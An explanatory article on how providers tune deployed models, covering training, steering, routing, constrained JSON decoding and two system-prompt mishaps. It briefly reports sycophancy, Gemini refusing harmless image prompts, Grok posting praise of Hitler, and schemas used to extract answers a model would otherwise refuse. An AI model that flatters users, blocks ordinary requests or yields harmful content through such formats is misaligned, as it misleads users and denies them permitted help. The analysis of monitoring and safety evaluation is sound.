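# Tuning deployed generative models to change the form and type of their responses

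## What can be changed in a model already in service

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models as services (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known) and keep adjusting them after release. Post-deployment tuning is any change to a model already in service that is meant to alter how it responds. The product's name often stays the same. For the first five months of 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log, list a more conversational default personality, two cuts to default thinking time, less "teaser-style" phrasing and fewer bullet-heavy replies, all in models already in use.

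Some of these changes affect response structure, meaning an answer's length, layout, use of lists and code blocks, or whether it comes as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. For example, a model that answered a request for a pancake recipe with three paragraphs last month might answer with a numbered list today. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a feature called Intelligent UI in October 2026, which lets it choose between plain text, diagrams and working tools such as a bill splitter.

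Response type is the kind of answer the user gets, such as a direct answer, a refusal, partial help, reassurance, or a referral to someone else. A person who asks whether to stop taking a prescribed drug might get a yes or no, general information that leaves the decision open, or advice to ring the pharmacist. Switching between these changes the type, even if every version is eighty words long. In practice, structure and type affect each other, since a model that has learned to answer in one line has little room for a warning.

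### From prompt to answer, one token at a time

Chat products rest on language models, which write one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The service first joins everything the model has to read into one long text: the provider's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message. The model passes the tokens of this text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers per token (the activations) into another, using the weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training has set. Out of the last layer comes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a short formula turns the scores into probabilities:

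p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. The service draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Early tokens therefore strongly affect the rest of the response. An answer that opens with a bullet mark tends to continue as a list, and one that opens with "Sorry" rarely goes on to give the help requested.

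A provider can intervene at nearly every point of this loop. The deepest intervention is to change the weights by further training. One of the two main ways to do this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. People or another model write the answers the provider wants, and training adjusts the weights so that each token of an example becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. (Formally, training minimises −Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1}), where x is the prompt and the y_i are the tokens of the example answer.) Training on five thousand answers without bullet points will teach a model to avoid bullet points, but it may also teach the model other features that those answers share.

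In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to supply the answer. Each source of scores is a reward signal: whether a sum is correct, whether users pressed the thumbs-up button, how warm a second model rates the reply. RL can train behaviour that would be hard to write down as examples, but it strengthens whatever the score rewards, which may not be what the provider intended.

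Activation steering changes a model's responses without changing its weights. While the model runs, software adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer, h′ = h + αv, where v is a direction that researchers have linked to a trait such as formality and α sets the strength of the change. This requires access to the activations, so the provider and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) can use it.

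The system prompt consists of instructions that the provider or a developer places before the user's message, and the model reads them like any other text. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* describes one that opens every conversation in the Claude apps and that Anthropic revises from time to time. As an example of how a prompt can shape format, an earlier version of the page mentioned always putting code snippets in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and code blocks. The revisions do not apply to the Claude API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, so the same model can behave differently in the app and in a customer's product. Outsiders can follow the edits only in part, because for current models Anthropic publishes a single version of the prompt, used in some chats with web search off.

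Decoding is the final step, in which the system selects a token using the model's probabilities. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format, so a service can use it to force its output into valid JSON.

An operator can also change which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it placed a router in front of a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness, according to its *GPT-5 system card*, the technical document that accompanied the launch. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheap plan. This changed the answers those users got to hard questions without retraining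 a model.

Routing can also serve safety. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky biology requests to the Fable 5 model and pass them to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Anthropic does something similar for its Opus models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* adds that the user sees a notice and that the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. Users can turn switching off, but a flagged request then pauses the chat. Routing changes the response type here because the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of the refusal a blunter system would give.

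Finally, developers can change the default settings. The important one at present is reasoning effort, how long a model works on a problem before it answers. ChatGPT offers a five-step slider for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, such controls may not help much, since users largely ignored the earlier model switcher. If so, most people will use the default level.

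The table compares the ways to change a deployed model. The times are rough estimates of how quickly each change is technically possible, and a careful provider would add days or weeks of testing.

| Lever | What changes | Who can change it | How fast it ships | How easily it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights, by imitation of examples | Provider; customers where the provider allows it; anyone with an open-weight model | Days to weeks | Easy to reload the old weights; hard to remove one side effect and keep the rest |
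| Reinforcement learning | Weights, by scores on the model's own responses | Mostly the provider; anyone with an open-weight model | Days to months | As for supervised fine-tuning |
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | Whoever runs the model | Hours, once the vector exists | Very easy: stop adding the vector |
| System prompt | Text placed before the user's message | Provider in its own apps; developers in theirs | Minutes to hours | Very easy: restore the old text |
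| Decoding | The rule for choosing the next token | Provider; developers through API options | At once, even per request | Very easy: switch the rule off |
| Routing | Which model answers | Provider; users and developers in part | Hours for a rule, longer for a trained router | Easy while the old model still runs |
| Default settings | Reasoning effort and similar values | Provider; users can often override | Minutes to hours | Very easy: reset the value |

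Even a mistake that is easy to undo stays in place until someone notices it. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally lowered the Extended setting too, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. The fix was presumably trivial, but for about three and a half weeks, people who had deliberately chosen longer reasoning got less of it.

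Outsiders often find it hard to tell which method a company used to change a model. OpenAI labeled its January 2026 personality change a system prompt update. When it made GPT-5.5 Instant use fewer bullet points that May, it described the result but not the method.

### What can go wrong, and how a provider would know

Tuning a model's tone or layout can disturb its safety behaviour, which here covers when it refuses, whether it stays accurate under pressure, and how much care it takes with vulnerable users. The usual measure for refusals is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. A model can achieve a low rate by refusing everything, so the rate is of little use without a count of the harmless requests refused. Some providers now aim for safe completion, which means helping as far as is safe instead of refusing outright. In September 2025,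 OpenAI adopted it as the refusal style in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The most visible failure of accuracy under pressure is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

Providers look for such damage before and during release. Offline evaluations run a fixed set of test prompts through the new version without live users, so they catch only problems that someone thought to test for. An A/B test shows two versions to different users and compares ratings and usage. It draws on real conversations, but it measures what people like, and a person in a bad state may well prefer the worse answer. An ablation removes one component, such as a line of the system prompt, and measures what changes. It is the best tool for finding which of several simultaneous edits did the harm. A rollback restores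 the previous version.

After release, the work becomes monitoring, which can mean two things. One is watching a service for changes in behaviour by sending the same prompts every week and comparing the answers. The other is watching a model's outputs, or the chain of thought it writes before its final answer, for misconduct. Anthropic's classifiers on Opus 5 do the second kind, checking the web pages, files and stored memories the model reads as well as what the user typed.

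An update meant to change the form of a model's responses can also affect their content. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The company had intended the update to improve the length of responses. It did not publish the size of the increase or explain how a change in length could cause it.

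There is still little standard practice for any of this. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature. Its *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) sorts post-deployment monitoring into categories and lists the open problems in each. NIST found repeated calls for more guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident tracking.

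### Two early cases

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made many people aware of the problem, though the models it tested are long out of date. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. One test used 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that runs submitted code against tests. The researchers submitted each answer exactly as the model had written it. The site accepted 52% of answers from the March version of GPT-4 and 10% from the June version.

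The June version wrapped its code in code-block markers, three backticks before and after, which a chat window displays as a grey box but Python rejects as a syntax error. Once Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the June version passed 70% of the problems while the March version stayed at 52%, so the code itself had not got worse. The markers would have looked like an improvement to someone reading in a chat window, but they would have broken a product that fed the answers straight into another program. A company with such a product would have had some right to complain, since the prompt had asked for the code only.

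The first version of the study lacked that second calculation, and many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique written in response, distinguishes capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns to predict text, and providers do not repeat that stage for an update. Fine-tuning is cheap and done regularly, and it determines which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. One should therefore expect behaviour to fluctuate while capability stays roughly the same.

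The critics also objected to the arithmetic test. The first version of the study asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June one called almost all of them composite, so the apparent collapse in mathematics looked like a change in the default guess. In a later version of the study, Chen and colleagues added composites and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because the critics had removed composites with small factors, whereas the study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Over half of those are even, and the March model could recognize even numbers as composite from the last digit.

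The March version also wrote out its steps, and here structure and accuracy do seem connected. The average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June, because the June version did not follow the request to think step by step and gave only its conclusion. That request had raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but did not raise it in June. The critics also found that the June version left out the steps, but they considered this less important because even the March version mostly listed the possible divisors without really testing them.

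The type of response also changed. In March, GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions that a model ought not to answer directly. In June it answered 5%, and its refusals had shrunk from a paragraph of reasons to a single sentence. Its response rate on a survey of public opinion questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, but they could not confirm this from outside the company. Some results improved for developers. In a question-answering program that expected replies in a particular format, GPT-4's rate of exact matches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had so often got the format wrong. Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether the models were improving or declining in general.

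The critique's practical conclusion holds regardless of the dispute over primes, because a change in behavior can break a user's software even if the model keeps the underlying capability. Providers offer dated snapshots, which are fixed versions that developers can use for a while, but eventually retire them. The software developer Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem, since nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes in undocumented ways. OpenAI now publishes notes, but in August 2024 it was still telling users that it had not worked out how to measure exactly how an updated GPT-4o differed, though it wanted to tell them.

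In February 2024 Google added pictures of people to its Gemini app, using its existing Imagen 2 model, and switched them off within three weeks. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the company's account. To avoid known faults of earlier image generators, Google had tuned the feature not to produce violent or sexual images or depictions of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as people in a particular historical setting, so those pictures were inaccurate. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts outright, so the product made errors in response type as well as content.

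Raghavan gave no figures and did not explain what made the model more cautious over time, so it is unclear from his account how far the tuning caused the refusals. Google seems to have learned of the problems largely through user complaints. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes, "robust evals" and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults, in a note to staff. An offline evaluation with a few dozen historical prompts would probably have exposed the inaccurate pictures. If the refusals increased gradually after launch, detecting them would have required sending the same harmless requests repeatedly and checking whether the model still answered.

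## Forcing answers into a JSON schema

A program that reads a model's answers needs them in the same form every time. In June 2023 GPT-4's code-block markers broke that consistency, and for about a year afterwards developers relied on strongly worded prompts, retries and clean-up scripts. Willison defined a function he never intended to run, because the model would return the function's inputs as structured data. In August 2024 OpenAI added a setting that makes the output match a format the developer specifies. For function calls it worked on models going back to June 2023, so developers could adopt it without changing models. Google and Anthropic offer similar modes, and *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three companies rely on constrained decoding.

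JSON represents data as objects (name-value pairs in curly braces) and arrays (lists in square brackets). A value can be text, a number, true, false, null (meaning empty), or another object or array. A calendar entry might read `{"event": "science fair", "day": "Friday", "guests": 2}`. A JSON schema is a separate document that describes the JSON a program will accept. It specifies which fields must appear, the type of each, whether extra fields are allowed, and sometimes a fixed set of permitted values. An answer in valid JSON can still break the program, for example by giving "two" where the schema requires a number. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarded only against malformed JSON, but OpenAI promises in its current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, that responses will also match the schema.

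OpenAI used both training and constrained decoding to make its models follow schemas. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports results from the company's own test of complicated schemas. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched fewer than 40% of them, and a new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand schemas, matched 93%. A model that fails on 7% of requests is still hard to build on, and constrained decoding raised the match rate to 100%. Other ways of shaping output don't offer this guarantee. Steering a model's activations toward JSON only makes JSON more likely, and a length limit in a system prompt works only as far as the model follows it.

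### How the mask works

Before the model writes anything, the service translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves, so an object can contain others of the same kind to any depth. Some other systems use a finite-state automaton, a diagram with a fixed number of states and arrows between them. This works for simple schemas, but an automaton cannot in general track how many brackets are open in deeply nested data. When OpenAI launched the feature, the translation took under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complicated one. The service then stored the result, so only the first request with a new schema was slow.

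During generation, the software compares the text so far with the grammar before each new token. It works out which tokens could come next in some valid document, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. The service then draws a token as usual. The permitted set keeps changing. At the start of a response an opening brace is fine, but once the model has written `{"val`, the first half of a field name, another brace would break the format. As a formula:

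p_C(v) = p(v) · 1[v ∈ A_t] / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ_{u ∈ A_t} p(u)

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v before masking, A_t is the set of tokens the grammar permits at step t, and the bracket equals 1 if v is in that set and 0 otherwise. Z_t is the total probability the model gave the permitted tokens before rescaling. If Z_t is 1, the mask changes nothing. If it is 0.01, the model would choose a forbidden token 99% of the time without the mask.

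Suppose a model must report the status of an invoice to an accounting program that accepts only "not paid" and "paid late". Each word is one token, and the probabilities here are invented. The model starts with "not" with probability 0.6, "paid" with 0.3 and "unclear" with 0.1. The grammar blocks "unclear", so Z_1 is 0.9, and the probabilities of "not" and "paid" rise to 0.67 and 0.33. After "not", the model would continue with "due" 90% of the time and "paid" 10% of the time. The schema doesn't allow "not due", so the mask removes "due" and "paid" becomes certain. After "paid", the model would continue with "late" 80% of the time and "early" 20% of the time. The schema doesn't allow "paid early" either, so "late" becomes certain.

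| Answer | Original probability | Masking step by step | In proportion to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| not paid | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 67% | 20% |
| paid late | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 33% | 80% |

The model originally assigned "paid late" four times the probability of "not paid". If the service chose between the two complete answers in proportion to those probabilities, it would return "paid late" 80% of the time. Masking step by step makes "not paid" the more likely result. At the first step, the software allows "not" because it can lead to a valid answer, without checking how likely that answer is. The model would almost never have followed "not" with "paid", but this becomes apparent only at the second step, when the first word is already fixed.

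In general, masking divides the original probability of a complete answer by the product of the Z values along that answer's path. This product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "not paid" and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "paid late". A proportional choice would divide both by 0.30, the total probability of all valid answers. To do that, the service would need to know the total probability of every candidate token's valid continuations, which it cannot compute for a long document. It could instead let the model write freely and discard invalid answers, which would take a little over three attempts on average here but might never succeed with a large schema. The distortion matters in practice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Park and colleagues that simple masking can produce text with correct syntax but degraded meaning.

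Masking seems to slow generation only modestly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), it slowed two small models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Verma had expected it to at least halve the output of a current serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once.

### The dispute over accuracy

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models scored worse when they had to reason inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned in ordinary text. Many developers concluded that constrained decoding makes models less intelligent, but turning on a JSON mode usually does more than block tokens that would break the schema. It also adds a format description to the prompt, and it moves the model's reasoning into a text field or removes it. Dottxt, a company in this field, objected the same year that the comparisons of constrained and unconstrained output had been unfair.

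In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) respond to this objection by arguing that the mask is mostly not to blame. They hold fixed the prompt, the format that counts as correct, and the reasoning the model has already written, and assume that the right answer, a sequence of tokens Y*, satisfies the constraint. Its probability under masking is then p(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T), where each Z is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens at that step along the path of Y*. No Z is greater than 1, so masking cannot lower the probability of Y*, and on average constrained decoding is at least as accurate as unconstrained decoding. If the mask removes at least one token to which the model gave some probability on that path, at least one Z is below 1 and the right answer becomes strictly more likely.

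In the invoice example, the mask raises the chance of a correct answer from 6% to 67% if the customer has not paid, and from 24% to 33% if the customer paid late. Both rise because the mask eliminates the 70% of cases in which the model would have written an answer the schema doesn't allow. But if the invoice is not due yet, the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, the schema contains no correct answer and the first assumption fails. The program then receives one of two false statements. Without the mask, it would usually have received the true answer, "not due", and rejected it with an error that someone could investigate. The proof doesn't count this change as a loss because it treats any answer in the wrong format as wrong.

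The other restriction is that the reasoning must be fixed. When the model reasons inside the schema, the constraint can affect the reasoning as well as the answer, so the inequality no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues treat this case separately and conclude that if a constraint keeps some good lines of reasoning and excludes others, its effect on accuracy is indeterminate in general. In one experiment, they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6 points on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition.

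The main experiments used open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. One task used school-level word problems from the GSM8K test, and another asked models to join the last letters of four names. With the same prompt and format, the constrained version nearly always did as well as the unconstrained one or better. Some gains were large. Llama3-8B, an older Meta model, went from 42.1% to 71.8% on the word problems when its output was constrained to JSON, and Google's Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7%.

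These gains apparently came from more answers being in the required format, not from better arithmetic. Without the mask, only 58.7% of Llama's responses followed the format, and dividing its score of 42.1 by 58.7 gives 72%, almost exactly its score with the mask. Nguyen and colleagues also counted correct JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in code-block markers, which they concede may seem harsh. A more tolerant parser would have accepted some of those answers without any constraint on the model.

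A good part of the remaining improvement came from giving the decoder information about the answer. For the last-letter task, requiring exactly four letters in the schema raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0% in a setting where the format constraint alone had added nothing. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "oyaa". Such a rule is useful when a developer knows the length of the answer in advance, but most schemas don't include this kind of information.

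Nguyen and colleagues also confirm what Tam and colleagues had observed. With the mask on in both cases, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% on the last-letter task when it reasoned in a JSON field, and 71.0% when it reasoned in plain text and switched to JSON only for the answer. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 93.3% and 95.7%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompt and the format it requests, which fits their comparisons. For a developer who turns on a JSON mode and sees accuracy fall, the cause matters mainly because it affects the remedy.

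### Evidence against the mask

Verma's measurements suggest the opposite. Three models each answered 200 GSM8K problems under three conditions: free text, JSON requested in the prompt, and JSON enforced by a grammar. Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
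| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points (noisy) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Requesting JSON did little damage and even helped two of the models, but enforcing it lowered Llama's score from 80.5% to 55.2%. Nguyen and colleagues had found nearly the reverse on the same test with a close relative of that model. Two differences may explain part of the conflict. Llama's high score with requested JSON suggests that Verma's scoring lost few answers to formatting, so the mask had few to recover. The enforced schema may also have left less room for working than Llama had used when it was only asked for JSON. In that case the constraint changed the reasoning, which the proof assumes stays the same. This is a guess, and the result is still a warning that the harm from enforcing JSON can vary greatly from one model to the next.

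Such measurements are also easy to get wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% when answering in free text, on a task where it normally scores about 92%. This happened because the model's thinking mode was still on, and long chains of reasoning hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied much smaller models, the kind that run on a phone or a cheap server. In the main experiment, three models with at most 1.7 billion weights solved 1,000 short puzzles each. A strict schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. For a program that accepts only valid JSON, the share of correct, usable answers fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers in the looser mode came in a form it could not use. Valid but wrong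 outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so a parser would miss errors that it would have caught in the looser mode.

In one of Ray's experiments, a calendar assistant built on Qwen2.5-1.5B had to return a meeting's details as a JSON object. Every output was valid, whether the prompt asked for the JSON or the decoder enforced the schema. But 91.5% of the bookings were right when the prompt asked for it, compared with only 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo produced a well-formed booking for 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

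A pure mask is very unlikely to have caused this. If a model's unconstrained outputs are all valid, a mask that removes only invalid tokens has almost nothing to remove, and the two modes should give nearly identical results. A likely cause is that the decoder's grammar was narrower than the schema. JSON permits fields in any order and flexible spacing, but decoding software often requires one order or layout, which can block the version that a model would otherwise produce. Nguyen's proof does not cover this case, since it treats the right answer as a single sequence of tokens and assumes that the constraint permits it. The serving software does matter, since the accuracy of one of Ray's models, SmolLM2, changed between two serving engines. SmolLM2 was also an exception in the main experiment, where the strict schema improved its score because the model had been so bad at producing JSON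 unaided.

Both sides make much the same recommendation, to let the model reason freely and apply the constraint at the end. In a small trial by Ray, this approach produced 40.7% correct answers and 100% valid output, compared with 26.8% correct for the answer-only schema. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that lets the model finish its ordinary response and then forces a short JSON answer, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. OpenAI's examples include a separate field for the reasoning steps before the answer. Nguyen and colleagues, like Verma, ran their format comparisons with the models' thinking modes off. A current reasoning model that writes its chain of thought before the JSON begins would presumably lose less accuracy, but none of these experiments measured that.

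Nguyen and colleagues are probably right that a mask should not reduce accuracy if it permits the correct answer and is applied after the reasoning. Deployed systems often fail to meet one of those conditions, and a developer cannot tell from the schema alone whether theirs meets both. A developer can test this by running the same prompts with and without schema enforcement, using the exact model and serving software that the product will use.

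### Large schemas on commercial services

The models in those experiments are small, and their operators can inspect the whole system. Ferguson and colleagues tested commercial systems, giving six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 35 PDF documents, including loan agreements, résumés, research papers and company filings, and asking for the contents as JSON. The schemas had 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts (51%) produced valid output. With the providers' structured-output modes, which are meant to guarantee valid output, only 77 did (37%).

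Most of the net loss of 30 came from the services rejecting some of the schemas. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, and some reject schemas that are too large or too deeply nested. The résumé schema had worked in 26 of 42 attempts as text in a prompt, but all three providers rejected it in structured mode, which accounts for 26 of the 30. The 369-field schema for company filings never produced a valid output in either mode. Developers see a rejection at once, usually before the product has any users.

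Where the services did accept a schema, structured mode raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. GPT-5 extracted 86.9% of the fields in loan agreements correctly with a prompt and 70.0% in structured mode. On research papers, its accuracy rose from 0% with a prompt to 32.3% in structured mode, and GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar may use up capacity the model needs for reading the document. This seems doubtful, because the software that applies the mask runs outside the model. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a model having trouble can skip a field or shorten a list in free text, but under the grammar must supply every required part, even if it runs out of space. Newer models have since replaced all six models, and the providers may have relaxed their limits.

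### Valid JSON with wrong values

Even a perfect mask guarantees only that an answer fits the schema, not that its values are correct. Singh and colleagues measured both in 21 models, using encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all converted to text first. Each prompt included a schema, but nothing enforced it. Over the whole set, every model produced JSON that matched the schema at least 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the individual values right. GPT-5.4 matched the schema on nearly all of the encyclopedia questions, but only 48.6% of its answers there were correct in every field. On meeting transcripts, the best model got 23.7% of the values right.

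The true error rate is somewhat lower than the reported one, because the scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American" and deducted points for correct lists in a different order. The researchers work for JigsawStack, whose own model came sixth of the 21 tested. Their examples show why these errors are hard to catch. In one meeting, the participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model entered "25 to 35" as the target age. The value is plausible and has the correct type, so only someone who checks the transcript will notice the mistake.

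Singh and colleagues then turned enforcement on for three models, using the 115 meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Schema compliance rose by almost ten points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI says its enforcement mode guarantees the format except when the model refuses or the response reaches the token limit. The test cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, so the limit may have caused the fall.

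Verma found the same division between valid and correct output in function calls, where a model selects a piece of software and fills in its inputs. With a schema, all of Qwen3-8B's calls were valid, up from 84.5%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced only valid calls even without the schema, and adding it did not change their accuracy. A developer who monitors only parsing errors would see none in all three cases, even though more than 40% of the calls were wrong.

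### Refusals that do not fit the schema

Models normally refuse in a sentence, which a schema doesn't allow if it requires an object beginning with a curly brace. If the mask applied without exception, it would block every token of "I'm sorry" and force the model to open the object and put something in each required field. The constraint on response structure would then change the response type from a refusal to an answer of some kind.

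OpenAI anticipated this when it launched the feature. A model can still decline an unsafe request, and the refusal arrives in a separate field of the service's reply, in place of the output that the schema describes. A developer's program can check this field before it reads the data, which is easier than searching ordinary text for apologetic phrases. A program that instead treats every mismatch as a formatting error and resends the request will hide refusals among its retries. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how the decoder lets a refusal past the mask. Someone who runs an open-weight model with a grammar engine may have no separate channel for refusals unless they build one.

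A schema needs room for partial help as well as refusals. If a medication app's schema asks only for a drug, a dose and a frequency, the model can fill in all three or refuse, but it has nowhere to give general information or advise the user to ring a pharmacist. A safe completion needs a field for caveats, or a permitted value that means "ask a professional". The schema also needs to allow for missing information. In one of OpenAI's examples, which extracts tasks from meeting notes, a task's owner and due date can be null. Otherwise, the model would have to name an owner even for tasks that nobody had taken on.

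Models also differ in how readily they decline to call a function when none of those available is suitable. In Verma's tests of such requests, Qwen3-8B correctly called none in 91.5% of cases and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%, although every function call that Mistral-7B wrote was valid JSON. For an assistant that can send messages or make purchases, the rate of correctly declining probably matters more than the rate of valid output.

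Masks could in principle make a model safer by blocking forbidden words, and Nguyen and colleagues tried a mild version of this. Models had to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, but the decoder blocked both words and offered alternatives such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". Accuracy was 5.6 to 9.2 points lower than without the constraint, and the best model still judged 85.8% of the reviews correctly. The researchers consider this promising for content filtering. However, the models mostly conveyed the same judgement in other words, so a word filter would do little against a harmful answer that can be phrased in many ways.

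Schemas can also be misused to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give, so a harmful-compliance rate measured in ordinary chat may not hold when a schema is attached. Providers would have to rerun both the harmful and the harmless test requests in structured mode and read what the model put in the fields, because counting valid outputs would score a refusal as a failure and a harmful answer as a success.

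## Two system prompt changes, in Claude Code and in Grok

A system prompt can't guarantee its result as a schema can, but a provider can use it to ask for qualities that no grammar could check, such as brevity, scepticism or a lighter tone. OpenAI edited a system prompt as an emergency patch for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and edited another to keep its coding agent, Codex, from bringing up certain creatures. Researchers have also made models sound warmer by prompting alone.

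Anthropic and xAI each made a system prompt change, largely about style, that went wrong, and both later explained what happened in some detail. Anthropic's change slightly reduced Claude Code's coding quality in April 2026. According to xAI, its change led Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to post praise of Hitler in July 2025.

### A word limit in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, in which Claude reads files, runs commands and edits code. Each of these actions is a tool call, and between calls Claude usually writes a little about what it has found and what it will do next. Claude does all of this under a long system prompt. Anthropic does not publish the prompt, but users can capture parts of it while the program runs. Mikhail (2025), in *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, compared the versions before and after a launch in September 2025 and found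 that it had shrunk from 188 lines to 169. Some of the removed lines were quick fixes that Anthropic seemed to have trained into the newer model.

In spring 2026 Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Opus 4.7, which wrote much more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra text made the model better at hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten the output by changing the model's training, the way the product displays the model's thinking, and the prompt. One new line in the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested the change for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations they ran, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

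Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the word limits lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April, four days after they took effect.

The calculation behind an ablation is a subtraction:

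effect of line i = S(P) − S(P without i)

S(P) is the average score on an evaluation with the full prompt. A negative effect means that the line lowers the score. Small effects are hard to detect because scores vary from run to run. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, and the model tries each task once and solves about 70% of them. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 4,200 attempts with each version of the prompt, or somewhat fewer if both versions are tested on the same tasks.

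Anthropic did not publish the size of the evaluation or say whether 3% meant percentage points or a share of the earlier score. But it found the drop in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Deleting one line risked little, so the company was right not to wait for better statistics.

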